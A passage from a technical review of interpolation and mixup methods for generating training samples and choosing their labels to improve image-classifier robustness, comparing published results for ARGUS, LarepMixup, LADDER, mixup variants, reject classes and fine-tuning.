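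In this study, "realistic" mostly means similar to the original. Ten students compared the altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures with their originals, and ARGUS scored above 3 out of 4 on average even at t = 0.3. Nobody asked the students which class the pictures showed, so some of the errors may be on pictures whose correct label is unclear. The changes are also large by the standards of robustness tests. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the mean squared error of 0.0036 at t = 0.1 corresponds to an L2 change of about 3.3, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5.

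ARGUS also had a "success rate" of 100% everywhere, but this means only that each original produced at least one error in 30,000 attempts.

The study has no results for t = 0, which would show how many errors come from reconstruction alone. A test with parts of the method removed gives some indirect evidence. At t = 0.2, replacing the VQ-VAE with an ordinary variational autoencoder lowered the SSIM from 0.822 to 0.659, and removing the discriminators lowered it to 0.697. These changes also lowered the error rate, from 39.96% to 32.28% and 36.94% respectively. Because the error rate fell as the SSIM worsened, poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain most of the errors, though it may explain some.

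Duan and colleagues then added 1,000 of the samples to the training data and fine-tuned the ResNet18 for ten epochs (passes through the data). With samples made at t = 0.3, its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 85.24% to 88.02%. With 1,000 extra real images instead, it rose to 85.72%.

### Blending hidden states without a decoder

Training doesn't require a picture at all. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Manifold Mixup*, blend the codes inside the classifier and never decode them. In each training step, they:

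1. pick a layer at random from a chosen set;
2. run two batches of samples through the network up to that layer;
3. blend the two sets of hidden states, and the labels, with the same random weight;
4. run the blended states through the remaining layers;
5. compute the loss and update the whole network, including the layers before the blend.

If the only layer in the set is the input, this is ordinary mixup.

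In pixel space, a point halfway between one pair of samples can also lie very close to one end of the line between another pair. The first pair gives the point a label of 50% for each class, while the second might give it 95% for one class, and the network can't fit both labels. When the blending happens inside the network, training also updates the earlier layers, so it can move the hidden states until such conflicts disappear. Verma and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network can remove the conflicts completely if the blended layer has at least as many dimensions as the number of classes minus one. Ten classes, for example, need at least nine dimensions.

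As a result, each class's hidden states vary in fewer directions. On MNIST, Verma and colleagues measured this variation by adding up all but the largest singular value of each class's hidden states. The total was 78.67 with ordinary training, 66.89 with mixup and 40.98 with manifold mixup. Less variation within classes leaves more of the space between them for uncertain predictions.

They claim better resistance only to single-step attacks, and warn against confusing this with full robustness, because the boundary may move away from the data in some directions but not others. The method also produces no samples that a person could inspect or use to test another classifier.

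### LarepMixup: whole codes or a mask

LarepMixup (latent representation mixup) blends latent representations and uses a separate image generator to turn the blends back into images. *Boost Off/On-Manifold Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning with Latent Representation Mixup* (2023) introduced the method, and Huang (2025) describes it more fully in *Research on Key Techniques for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Huang argues that a classifier's hidden layers capture the structure of the data poorly, so blends of hidden states may not correspond to any real input.

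The generator is a StyleGAN2-ADA network, which generates an image from a code of 512 numbers. It has no encoder, so the method finds a training image's code by starting from a random code and taking 1,000 gradient steps to make the generated image resemble the training image. Training the CIFAR-10 generator took 16.9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 7.7 hours to train a robust classifier with the finished codes. Neither figure includes the time to find the codes, but one set of codes can be reused to train any number of classifiers.

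LarepMixup can mix two codes in two ways. Convex mixing blends them along a straight line, with one random weight for all 512 numbers. Mask mixing copies each number from one code or the other, so it is feature-wise interpolation with weights of 0 and 1. Masks make more sense on codes than on pixels. Suppose the code for the white dot also stores brightness, and we mix a dim dot at position 3 with a bright dot at position 7. A mask can produce a bright dot at position 3, which is an ordinary picture. On CIFAR-10, convex mixing gave smooth transitions in brightness, colour and outline, while mask mixing kept each feature from one picture or the other.

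Both modes use soft labels. Convex mixing blends the labels with the same weight as the codes, and mask mixing weights them by the share of numbers copied from each code, regardless of what those numbers represent. For example, if position alone determines a dot's class, the bright dot at position 3 belongs entirely to the source's class, but mask mixing would label it 50% for each class.

LarepMixup mixes images from the same class and from different classes. Same-class mixes are meant to act as new, realistic samples, and different-class mixes are meant to fill the space around the decision boundary. The mixing weights are random, so LarepMixup doesn't search for the boundary either. It then fine-tunes an existing classifier on equal numbers of mixed and original images.

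Huang tested the result against attacks that change pixels and attacks that change the latent code before decoding. The table shows accuracy for one network, PreActResNet-18, averaged over six training runs for each mixing method. "Latent PGD" applies PGD to the latent code.

| Training | CIFAR-10 unaltered | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 latent PGD | SVHN unaltered | SVHN AutoAttack | SVHN latent PGD |
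|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.37% | 7.59% | 21.68% | 95.97% | 29.21% | 6.78% |
| Mixup | 84.48% | 56.63% | 44.11% | 94.39% | 51.25% | 18.48% |
| Manifold mixup | 71.10% | 44.08% | 38.64% | 89.15% | 53.60% | 22.19% |
| LarepMixup, convex | 84.02% | 66.98% | 46.72% | 94.38% | 56.66% | 19.59% |
| LarepMixup, mask | 84.60% | 63.69% | 44.80% | 94.42% | 53.34% | 19.90% |

LarepMixup beats pixel mixup under every reported attack, but only slightly under latent PGD, where mixing latent codes might be expected to help most. The gap under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is about ten points, with standard deviations of about ten points for mixup and six for convex mixing.

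The robustness figures are doubtful. On CIFAR-10, the convex version kept 72.65% accuracy under PGD but only 68.86% under FGSM, although PGD takes many steps and should do more damage than single-step FGSM. The PGD step size was also twice the perturbation budget, so each step pushed most pixels to the edge of the allowed range and left little room for refinement.

The results on ten groups of ImageNet classes are even stranger. With convex mixing, accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 0% to 3.74%, while accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack rose from 0.10% to 84.61%. CW looks for the smallest change that works and had no fixed budget in these tests, so a network that AutoAttack defeats almost every time should not resist it. Huang most likely made the adversarial examples against the original network and reused them on the retrained one, although the dissertation describes an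 attacker with full access to the model. If so, the figures show only that the old adversarial examples stopped working, and new ones might still be easy to find.

The mixing mode did matter on those ImageNet pictures. Accuracy under latent PGD was 20.43% with ordinary training, 27.99% with masks and 58.76% with convex mixing. Mixing three pictures instead of two did not help in either mode.

### LADDER: crossing the boundary without a guide

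In the toy classifier, the shortest L2 path to the boundary runs perpendicular to it, along the normal (4, 1, 0), and needs no guide. Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022) apply this idea of following the normal to latent codes in *LADDER*, which develops their 2019 method, LAD (latent adversarial defence).

The code is the input to the classifier's last layer, which is 500 numbers for their MNIST network. The last layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat in this space. LADDER estimates it by fitting a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, to the codes of a few hundred samples. It then moves a source's code z to

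z + εβd,

where d is the normal, ε is the step size and β is a set of learned weights that emphasise some parts of the code. (Because of β, the direction is not exactly the normal.) A separately trained decoder draws the new picture, and the classifier trains on it with the source's original label.

Blending toward a guide sample fixes both the direction and the end point. LADDER needs only a pair of classes and a step size, and it can continue past the boundary indefinitely. But it has no real sample at the far end to keep the latent code within the range of the data. There is also no known limit on how much a short step in latent space can change the pixels, and Zhou and colleagues leave finding one to future work.

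They compared LADDER with training on examples from standard attacks. In the main tests, the attacker had no access to the trained network and made the examples elsewhere. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, which the network classified as smiling or not smiling. The last column gives the best result among networks trained on standard attacks, excluding the one trained on PGD itself.

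| Dataset | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: PGD-trained | Unaltered: LADDER | Under PGD: ordinary | Under PGD: LADDER | Under PGD: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.13% | 90.79% | 99.12% | 29.93% | 49.20% | 80.91% |
| SVHN | 93.85% | 87.75% | 91.71% | 17.16% | 16.82% | 20.62% |
| CelebA | 91.40% | 89.55% | 91.95% | 13.90% | 27.60% | 43.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.99% | 79.12% | 85.92% | 56.87% | 60.18% | 79.46% |

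LADDER preserves accuracy on unaltered pictures much better than PGD training does, but it gives little protection against PGD attacks. Zhou and colleagues judge this trade-off by ranking the networks on unaltered pictures and on each attack, then averaging the ranks. LADDER has the best average rank on SVHN and CelebA, but on CIFAR-10 it is well behind networks trained on CW or on JSMA, an attack that changes only the most influential pixels.

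Average ranks can hide very large differences. When the attacker had full access to the MNIST network, LADDER had the best average rank, yet its accuracy under PGD was 9.02%, compared with 76.28% for the network trained on FGSM.

Ordinary adversarial training also failed to protect against LADDER's examples. On SVHN, the unprotected network classified 42.48% of them correctly, and the five networks trained on standard attacks did slightly worse, at 39% to 42%. LADDER training raised accuracy to 74.04%. Resistance to pixel changes seems largely separate from resistance to latent changes, so a classifier that faces both kinds of change needs to be trained for each.

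### Larger steps and ambiguous pictures

As the step grows, a decoded digit gradually turns into another one. In one LADDER example, a 2 becomes a 3, and Zhou and colleagues find the pictures at steps of 7 and 9 hard even for people to judge. The largest steps, up to 30, produce distorted pictures. LAD includes an example of a 1 moved towards 7. The classifier labels it 7 at a step of 10 and 3 at a step of 14, while people would more likely see a 1 at the first step and a 7 at the second. These claims about what people see are the researchers' own impressions, not the results of a test with volunteers.

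Both methods keep the source's label however large the step is, so a picture that now looks like a 7 can enter the training data as a 1. In the LAD experiments, accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits fell as the step increased, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the growing number of ambiguous examples. In the LADDER experiments, accuracy fell and then recovered slightly, with all changes within 1.56 percentage points. The loss of accuracy on digits is therefore small, at least when the altered pictures are a small share of the training data (4,500, against 60,000 originals).

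LAD's best result, a rise in MNIST accuracy from 99.13% to 99.34%, calls for further caution because Zhou and colleagues made the extra training images from images in the test set and then measured accuracy on that same test set.

### Choosing between input and latent blending

For images, the choice of method should depend on the purpose. Pixel blending is better for locating a boundary precisely or staying within a small budget, because it adds no reconstruction error. Latent blending is better for test pictures that people will look at, if a good generator exists for that kind of image. For training alone, blending hidden states is the way to use a learned representation that takes the least computation, though Huang's figures for manifold mixup show that it can lower accuracy on unaltered images considerably.

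A quick check before interpolating in latent space is to encode and decode some correctly classified samples without blending them. If the classifier gets many of the reconstructions wrong, it will be hard to tell how much of any later error comes from the guide rather than from the reconstruction.

Words, like categories in a table, have no intermediate values, so text has to be blended in a learned representation. Huang suggests replacing the image generator with BERT, a network that turns text into codes, but did not test this. A model can be trained on the blended codes directly, but producing test inputs would require a decoder that writes sentences, which BERT lacks. If a decoder were added, its output would also change in jumps, much like that of ARGUS's quantiser, and changing a single word such as "not" can reverse the correct label.

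In tables, numerical columns can be blended directly, and categorical values can be copied whole, as NICE does. A learned code could keep related columns consistent, such as age and years in a job. But the decoder still has to choose a category for each record, and the resulting combination of values may be impossible. Huang proposes an autoencoder for network traffic records, again without testing it, and the experiments with ARGUS and LADDER used only images. Direct blending with explicit rules about which records are valid is therefore the safer starting point for tabular data.

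## Choosing the label for an interpolated sample

An interpolated sample needs a label before a network can train on it, but the two samples it blends have different labels. The usual choices are to keep the source sample's label, split the label between the two classes (a soft label), or assign the blend to a reject class.

### Three labels for one toy point

The midpoint of the toy line, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has a score of 0.3, which gives B a probability of 0.57 and A a probability of 0.43. To include the reject class, suppose the classifier has a third output whose score starts halfway between those of A and B, so its probability is 0.33.

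| Label | Loss now | Effect of training on this point alone |
|---|---|---|
| Source label, A | 0.85 | Lowers the score without limit |
| Soft label, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | Lowers the score from 0.3 to 0 |
| Reject class | 1.11 | Raises the third output above the other two |

Keeping label A pushes the boundary past the midpoint towards the guide. This is right if the blend still clearly belongs to A. Ordinary adversarial training makes this assumption about its small changes, but here every feature has moved by 0.3, three times the earlier budget of 0.1. If the point belongs to B, the network is learning from a wrong label. The label also depends on which sample the blending started from, since moving b halfway towards a gives the same point with label B.

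With the soft label, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two classes tie, so training moves the boundary onto the midpoint and keeps it there. The network learns to be uncertain about the blend, which is wrong if the blend clearly shows one of the two classes or a third.

The reject class creates a strip between A and B where the classifier gives no answer. Real inputs can fall in this strip too, such as an untidy 3 that people can still read. The classifier should label that 3, and someone has to deal with every input it rejects.

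### Mixup's label rule

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed the best-known soft-label rule. Each step draws random pairs of training samples and a random t, and trains the network on

x = (1 − t)a + tb, with the label (1 − t)yₐ + t·y_b.

Here yₐ and y_b are one-hot labels, lists with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A blend of 30% dog picture and 70% cat picture gets the label 0.3 dog, 0.7 cat. The weight t comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. With α = 1, all values of t are equally likely. As α approaches 0, nearly all values of t are close to 0 or 1, and mixup becomes ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, α from 0.1 to 0.4 helped, but large α made the network underfit.

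They also tested which parts of the method matter. The table shows the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. "Fixed smoothing" spreads a set share of the label (0.2 here) over all ten classes, regardless of t.

| Inputs | Labels | Error, weak decay | Error, strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One-hot | 5.53% | 5.18% |
| Blended | Mixed in proportion to t | 4.24% | 4.68% |
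| Blended | One-hot, from the nearer sample | 5.17% | 5.72% |
| Blended | Fixed smoothing | 4.98% | 5.06% |

Blending the inputs achieves little unless the label changes with t. *AdaMixup* (2025), a defence against membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data), still gives each blend the label of the sample with the larger share, because mixed labels can be ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, this rule did worse than ordinary training under strong weight decay.

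Mixup also made the network less likely to predict a third class between two training samples, a problem that often made bisection fail. It helped much less with robustness. Compared with ordinary training on ImageNet, it cut the error under FGSM from 90.7% to 75.2%, but under a ten-step version of the attack only from 99.9% to 99.6%.

### How source labels and soft labels are related

Keeping the source label and mixing the labels look like opposite choices, but Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, proved that they can amount to the same thing on average. The proof starts from the form of the cross-entropy loss,

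L(x, y) = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ(x),

where pₖ(x) is the predicted probability of class k. The label appears only as a set of weights, so a mixed label gives a mixed loss:

L(x, (1 − t)yₐ + t·y_b) = (1 − t)L(x, yₐ) + t·L(x, y_b).

At t = 0.25, for example, the toy blend has a score of −0.45. Its loss is 0.493 with label A and 0.943 with label B, so its mixup loss is 0.75 × 0.493 + 0.25 × 0.943 = 0.606.

Each term on the right has a one-hot label. The first is the loss for a moved a quarter of the way to b, with a's label. The second is the loss for b moved three-quarters of the way to a, with b's label. Archambault and colleagues call training on such samples directional adversarial training.

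The remaining question is how far this scheme has to move its samples to match mixup. Let p(t) be the density of t in mixup, and let u be the share of the way that a sample moves before training on it with its own label. The first kind of term contributes moves of u = t with weight (1 − u)p(u). The second contributes moves of u = 1 − t with weight t·p(t), which is (1 − u)p(1 − u). If every pair occurs as often in the order (a, b) as in the order (b, a), the two contributions add up to the density

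q(u) = (1 − u)[p(u) + p(1 − u)].

If t is uniform, p is 1 everywhere and q(u) = 2(1 − u). Short moves are the most common, and the average move is a third of the way to the guide. The integral of q from ½ to 1 is ¼, so a quarter of the samples lie nearer the guide but carry the source label. With α = 0.2, a setting that Zhang and colleagues used on ImageNet, the share is about a tenth.

Mixup averages the doubtful labels that come from keeping the source's label, rather than avoiding them. If a blend is 70% dog and 30% cat, labeling it "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time has the same expected loss as using mixup's soft label, even though "cat" looks like a mistake.

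The result assumes that the pairs are symmetric. Random pairing satisfies this in the long run, but pairing each source with its nearest neighbour usually doesn't, because b can be the nearest neighbour of a without a being the nearest neighbour of b. The equality also holds only for the expected loss, averaged over the random draws of t. The losses on a single batch will differ, although the gap shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Archambault and colleagues argue that the two schemes should then reach nearly the same solution, but they leave a sharper proof to later work.

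The distribution of moves also matters. If directional training chose u uniformly, a blend at any point on the line would be equally likely to carry either label, so the network would learn to give both labels equal probability even right beside a. Under the nearer-sample rule, by contrast, the label switches abruptly at the midpoint, which is why the rule's poor results in the table don't contradict the equivalence.

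Archambault and colleagues also define "untied" mixup, where the label's proportions can differ from the image's, and show that it covers every directional scheme. Their best version had an error of 21.86% on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.94% for mixup, and there was no real difference on CIFAR-10. On these figures the improvement over mixup is very small, though Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2020) describe it as an improvement in a later version of the paper. The 2019 experiments measured only accuracy on unaltered images.

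Directional training is also only loosely "adversarial", because it picks its guide and its distance at random and never searches for the change that raises the loss most. Its equivalence to mixup is therefore no reason to expect mixup to resist attacks as adversarial training does, and mixup's 99.6% error under the ten-step attack suggests that it doesn't.

### Labels exactly on the boundary

Some methods search for the boundary instead of drawing t at random. If a line crosses the boundary once, the search finds the same point from either end. In the toy example, this point is (0.44, 0.44, 0.44), which is 40% of the way from a to b and 60% of the way from b to a. With source labels, it enters the training data once as A and once as B. The two labels average to (0.5, 0.5), which the classifier already predicts there, so the two updates cancel out.

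Mixup labels the same point (0.6, 0.4) because the source makes up 60% of it. Training on this label lowers the score and moves the crossing towards the midpoint of the line. Source labels move the boundary here only if one class supplies more of the sources, in which case they move it away from that class. The soft label is the better choice for putting the boundary halfway between the classes, provided that the correct answer changes halfway between the samples.

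### When the guide's share is the wrong label

Mixing labels in the same proportions as the inputs often gives the wrong label. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, give an example in which the points −1 and 1 on a line belong to one class and 0 belongs to another. Blending −1 and 1 equally gives 0, with a label that contradicts the real sample there. In their simple model, such collisions reduce the margin, a measure of how decisively the classifier separates the classes, from 1/2 to 7/16. They also prove that proportional labels can shrink the margin without any collision in another simple model. On one artificial dataset of two circles, mixup's accuracy was about 34 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training.

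A network can therefore fit the real data perfectly and still have a poor mixup loss. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this with the inputs −1, 0 and 1, whose correct outputs are their squares. The curve x² fits all three, but for blends of −1 and 1 it falls short of the mixup target by an average of 2/3, so a different curve has a lower mixup loss. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) also constructs a case where mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, but shows that it succeeds under fairly mild conditions. Whether mixup fails therefore depends on how the classes are arranged.

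Sohn and colleagues address this by ignoring t and relabeling the blend. They fit a generative model to each class, estimate how likely each class is to produce the blend, and divide each estimate by the total. If the estimates for three classes are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.03, the label is about (0.02, 0.95, 0.03), even if the blend came from the first and third classes. On 109 datasets with few features, the method helped mixup improve both ordinary accuracy and robustness. It would probably work less well on photographs, because it needs probability estimates that depend on the class, and the estimates from Fetaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models hardly varied between classes.

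Text has the same problem. *inversedMixup* (2026) turns blended codes back into readable sentences, so their labels can be checked by hand. Some sentences belonged entirely to one of the two original classes, and others belonged to neither. To address this, the paper uses a language model to read each sentence and assign it a single label.

People can label blended images. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, showed 81 participants blends of CIFAR-10 images, named the two classes, and asked them to estimate the proportions and rate their confidence. The typical answer for an even blend was close to 50%, but as the proportions changed, the answers followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Answers also varied widely between images. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of an automobile and a bird to be 87% automobile.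 Because participants knew the two classes, the experiment couldn't measure how often a blend looks like a third class. In a small additional test with eight people, some assigned probability to other classes.

Basing the labels on human judgments did not always improve the network. Collins and colleagues trained networks on 7,000 ordinary images and 2,070 blends, and compared their predictions with people's labels for test images. The cross-entropy, where lower is better, was 1.65 with mixup's labels and 1.78 with the proportions people gave. It fell to 1.48 when the labels were also softened where people were unsure. The researchers also fitted a curve to the human answers for each pair of classes and used it in full mixup training, but the result was almost the same as with mixup's own rule (1.16 against 1.15). The gain seems to come from identifying which blends people are unsure about,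 which a rule based only on t and the two classes can't do.

Feature-wise interpolation makes the soft label even harder to define, because there is no single t. Averaging the weights would give the toy blend with weights (1, 1, 0) a label of only two-thirds B, although it has the guide's values in both features that affect the score. Keeping the source label, as the patent application by Li, Wu and colleagues does for its fine-tuning samples, would be worse here because it would label the point A. Weighting each feature by its importance would give the label B, but if the importance comes from the classifier itself, the label mostly repeats the classifier's own prediction.

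### Putting the midpoints in a reject class

In their August 2018 experiments, Abbasi and colleagues filled the reject class with 15,000 midpoints between nearest neighbours of different classes. They also tried real images from outside the task, using printed letters for the MNIST network and CIFAR-100 images, minus the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, for the CIFAR-10 network. They recommend choosing an outside collection whose images an ordinary network assigns evenly across its classes, since images that all fall into one or two classes leave most of the space uncovered.

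To test the result, they made adversarial examples on a separate ordinary network and transferred them. The table shows the results under FGSM. An error is an answer that is neither correct nor a rejection.

| Reject-class data | MNIST correct | MNIST rejected | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 correct | CIFAR-10 rejected | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.14% | – | 65.86% | 36.16% | – | 63.84% |
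| Midpoints | 10.47% | 83.31% | 6.22% | 38.98% | 6.93% | 54.09% |
| Outside images | 19.15% | 65.19% | 15.66% | 31.90% | 36.81% | 31.29% |
| Both | 0.34% | 99.59% | 0.07% | 29.50% | 45.11% | 25.39% |

(The first two MNIST figures add up to 101%, so one of them must be a misprint.)

On MNIST, midpoints alone removed most of the errors by making the network reject inputs, but it also rejected many altered digits that the ordinary network had classified correctly. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. A bank can send a doubtful cheque to a clerk, but a car can't decline to interpret a road sign.

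With midpoints alone, the CIFAR-10 network rejected only 6.93% of the altered images. This is probably because a half-and-half blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, which a network can learn to recognise without learning anything about a single photograph with faint noise. The same network rejected just 5% of the CIFAR-100 images, so it had evidently not learned to recognise unfamiliar inputs in general. An altered digit, with grey added around its strokes, may have more in common with a blend of two digits.

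Combining midpoints with outside images reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 25.39%, but outside images alone reduced it to 31.29%, so most of the improvement came from real images. On unaltered test images, accuracy fell from 90.53% to 86.65% and the network rejected 8.74% of the images, but it also gave fewer wrong answers (4.61%, down from 9.47%). With midpoints alone, accuracy hardly changed, at 90.38%.

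One advantage of the midpoints is that they aren't tied to a particular attack. When Abbasi and colleagues filled the reject class with examples from an iterative version of FGSM, the CIFAR-10 network rejected every FGSM example but only 1.5% of those from the CW attack. With midpoints in the reject class instead, it rejected 8% of the CW examples, which is better but still few.

The experiments don't include a full adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the reject class and searches for inputs that the network assigns to a wrong class instead. Abbasi and colleagues examined attacks made directly on their networks, but they only counted how often the path of an attack entered the reject class and how often it entered a wrong class. Paths entered the reject class more often. An attacker might therefore need more steps or a larger change to the input, but the count doesn't show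 how often a determined attacker would succeed.

Later work combined an extra class with soft labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* that requiring the source label for every adversarial example is too strict. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four standard methods and found that the methods mostly failed on the same images, with up to 40% of the adversarial examples succeeding against all four. Their alternative adds a "dummy" class for each real one. An altered image of a cat gets a label split between "cat" and "dummy cat", and the system reports either answer as "cat". This looked very robust under AutoAttack, but in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an attack that also steers away from the dummy class, which cut the measured robustness of a leading defence of this kind from 58.61% to 29.52%. A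 reject class works differently, but its results also need to be tested with attacks that take the extra class into account.

### Features that classes share

Research on adversarial training gives another reason to prefer soft labels. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied features that help a network recognise more than one class, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. Wheels help distinguish both classes from birds and frogs, but a wheel on an automobile also raises the score for "truck", which the loss penalises when the label is one-hot. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels.

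To measure this, Wei and colleagues recorded how much each internal feature contributed to the score of the correct class on adversarial examples, averaged the contributions within each class, and added up the positive similarities between classes. In a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 8/255, the total was 25.6 when the network was most robust, at 47.8% accuracy under attack. By the end of training, the total had fallen to 9.0 and the accuracy to 42.5%. Neither fell much when the network was trained on soft labels predicted by a second network, called the teacher.

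A small theoretical model supports the explanation, although the two declines could have a common cause. The model has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the others. Above a certain perturbation budget, training with one-hot labels gives the shared features no weight, even though some weight on them would make the classifier more likely to be correct under attack. Label smoothing raises the budget at which this happens.

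For interpolated samples, the finding counts most clearly against keeping the source label. A blend of an automobile and a truck contains a lot of evidence for "truck", some of it shared by both classes. The label "automobile" penalises all of that evidence, and a soft label penalises it less. But this doesn't show that mixup's proportions are right. A teacher gives "truck" some probability because the picture has features of a truck, whereas mixup divides the label between "automobile" and the class of a randomly drawn image, which may be "frog". Wei and colleagues tested labels from a teacher, though not on blends, so a teacher's prediction for the blend may be a better target than t.

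How soft a label should be is also unsettled. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that ordinary label smoothing doesn't do enough for hard examples and argues for smoothing in proportion to difficulty. Samples near the boundary are hard almost by definition, so this favours very soft labels for them. By contrast, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) recommends sharper labels for hard classes (a smoothing coefficient of 0.05) and softer ones for easy classes (0.35). This made robustness more even across classes and slightly better on average than using 0.2 for all. The two results are compatible because the first concerns single examples and the second whole classes, but together they rule out always giving harder cases softer labels.

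The largest reported gain from changing labels is also the hardest to believe. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, lengthened the label with extra entries that record which transformation an image has undergone. The correct class keeps 97% of the label, and the remaining 3% goes to the transformation. On ImageNet, this cut the error of an adversarially trained network from 32.18% to 26.70% on unaltered images, and from 70.32% to 32.70% under 40-step PGD. (The 53.5% improvement in the abstract is the relative reduction in the second figure.)

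If these figures held up, the network would lose only six percentage points of accuracy under attack, at a budget of 0.03, nearly twice the usual one for ImageNet. That would be remarkable for such a small change to the label, but Amerehi and Healy tested only PGD. The extra outputs may divert the attack much as dummy classes do, since raising them can increase the loss without giving any wrong class the highest score. The better accuracy on unaltered images doesn't depend on the attack, so it is a more reliable reason to try adjusted labels.

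## Training and fine-tuning on the samples

Once the generated samples have labels, a developer can use them to fine-tune a finished classifier, which means training it a little further. The developer can also train a network from scratch and make fresh samples against it in every batch, as adversarial training does.

### Repairing a trained classifier

Li and colleagues designed FeaCP with fine-tuning in mind. They treat its samples as extra training data that can repair "bugs" in a trained model without the time that full retraining takes. To correct a region instead of a single point, they fine-tune on a "vicinity distribution", a cloud of further samples around each generated one. The patent application by Li and colleagues describes how to build the cloud:

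1. Subtract the source a from the generated sample x to get the change, x − a.
2. Set up a Gaussian distribution with this change as its mean and a preset standard deviation σ.
3. Draw several changes from the distribution and add each one to the source.
4. Give every resulting image the source's label and add it to the training set.
5. Fine-tune the classifier on the enlarged set.

(The claims name the change as the mean but do not specify how a draw becomes an image. Adding it to the source is the natural reading.)

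Each new image is the generated sample plus random noise. The claims do not specify the value of σ, the number of draws or the length of the fine-tuning.

Spreading noise widely around a badly placed sample cannot make up for its position. In the toy classifier, noise with standard deviation σ in every feature gives the score a standard deviation of about 4.1σ. If x is on the boundary, half the draws fall on each side. If the search has continued to the point of highest loss, (0.8, 0.8, 0.2), the score is 1.8, and with σ = 0.1 fewer than one draw in 100,000 lands back in A.

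Real images make this worse because they have so many features. Noise with σ = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.74, but it typically moves the image only 0.03 towards or away from a flat boundary, because the rest of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. A σ large enough to move a distant sample across the boundary would cover the picture in visible static, and the network would mostly learn about noisy pictures.

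Using the source label makes the problem worse when the search overshoots. The point (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) is then labeled A but differs from the guide, a real sample of B, only in the third feature. Fine-tuning can fit both labels only by making the classifier depend on that feature, which will lower accuracy on real data if the feature is unrelated to the class.

Some early experiments also support training on samples close to the boundary. *DeepFool* (2015) fine-tuned MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on only altered training images, for five epochs at half the learning rate. Images that DeepFool moved just across the boundary could improve test accuracy, whereas FGSM images lowered it in every experiment. Magnifying DeepFool's changes made the networks less robust. These experiments predate AutoAttack, so the robustness results need retesting, but they suggest that stopping the search near the boundary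 matters more than the exact value of σ.

### Cost and the share of generated data

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, describe full adversarial training as computationally intensive and sensitive to its settings. With seven-step PGD, each batch needs seven passes through the network for the attack and one for the update, so 200 epochs take roughly as much computation as 1,600 ordinary ones. Fine-tuning for five epochs on a fixed set could take about a fifteenth of that, or 105 epochs' worth, if the search for the samples takes 100 rounds of one pass each. But a search with four guides may also have to compute each guide's loss in every round, which would raise the total to about 505, nearly a third of the computation for full adversarial training.

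This approach saves computation only if the samples are generated just once. As the network changes, they stop being the hardest for it to classify, and generating new ones requires another search.

Fine-tuning can come close to full adversarial training. ARREST, a 2023 method, fine-tunes a normally trained network on adversarial examples while keeping its latent representations near the original ones. In *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) list its accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as 86.63% on unaltered images and 46.14% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.78% and 47.63% for standard adversarial training. The comparison is not quite even, because the ARREST checkpoint was chosen for the highest sum of the two accuracies, while the standard adversarial training checkpoint was chosen for its accuracy under PGD. ARREST also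 doesn't use blends, so it shows only that starting from a trained classifier is reasonable.

Researchers differ on how much of the training data to generate. Among the latent-space methods, Duan and colleagues generated about 2% of it, while Huang generated half. A small share is safer when the samples keep the source's label, because any wrong labels do less damage.

### Attack, then blend

Training from scratch can combine mixup with adversarial training, and the order of the two operations matters. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, attack first:

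1. Blend random pairs of unaltered images and their labels, and compute the loss.
2. Attack each unaltered image separately with PGD.
3. Blend pairs of the attacked images, with their original labels in the same proportions, and compute the loss.
4. Average the two losses and update the network.

The blending can use ordinary mixup or manifold mixup, which blends hidden states. The table gives accuracies for a wide residual network, converted from the error rates in the final version of the paper, which differ from those in earlier versions. The PGD columns show accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255. The "PGD" row is adversarial training without blending, which also used both unaltered and attacked images.

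| Training | CIFAR-10 unaltered | CIFAR-10 PGD | SVHN unaltered | SVHN PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.57% | 0.00% | 96.93% | 1.41% |
| PGD | 87.68% | 45.13% | 93.86% | 46.53% |
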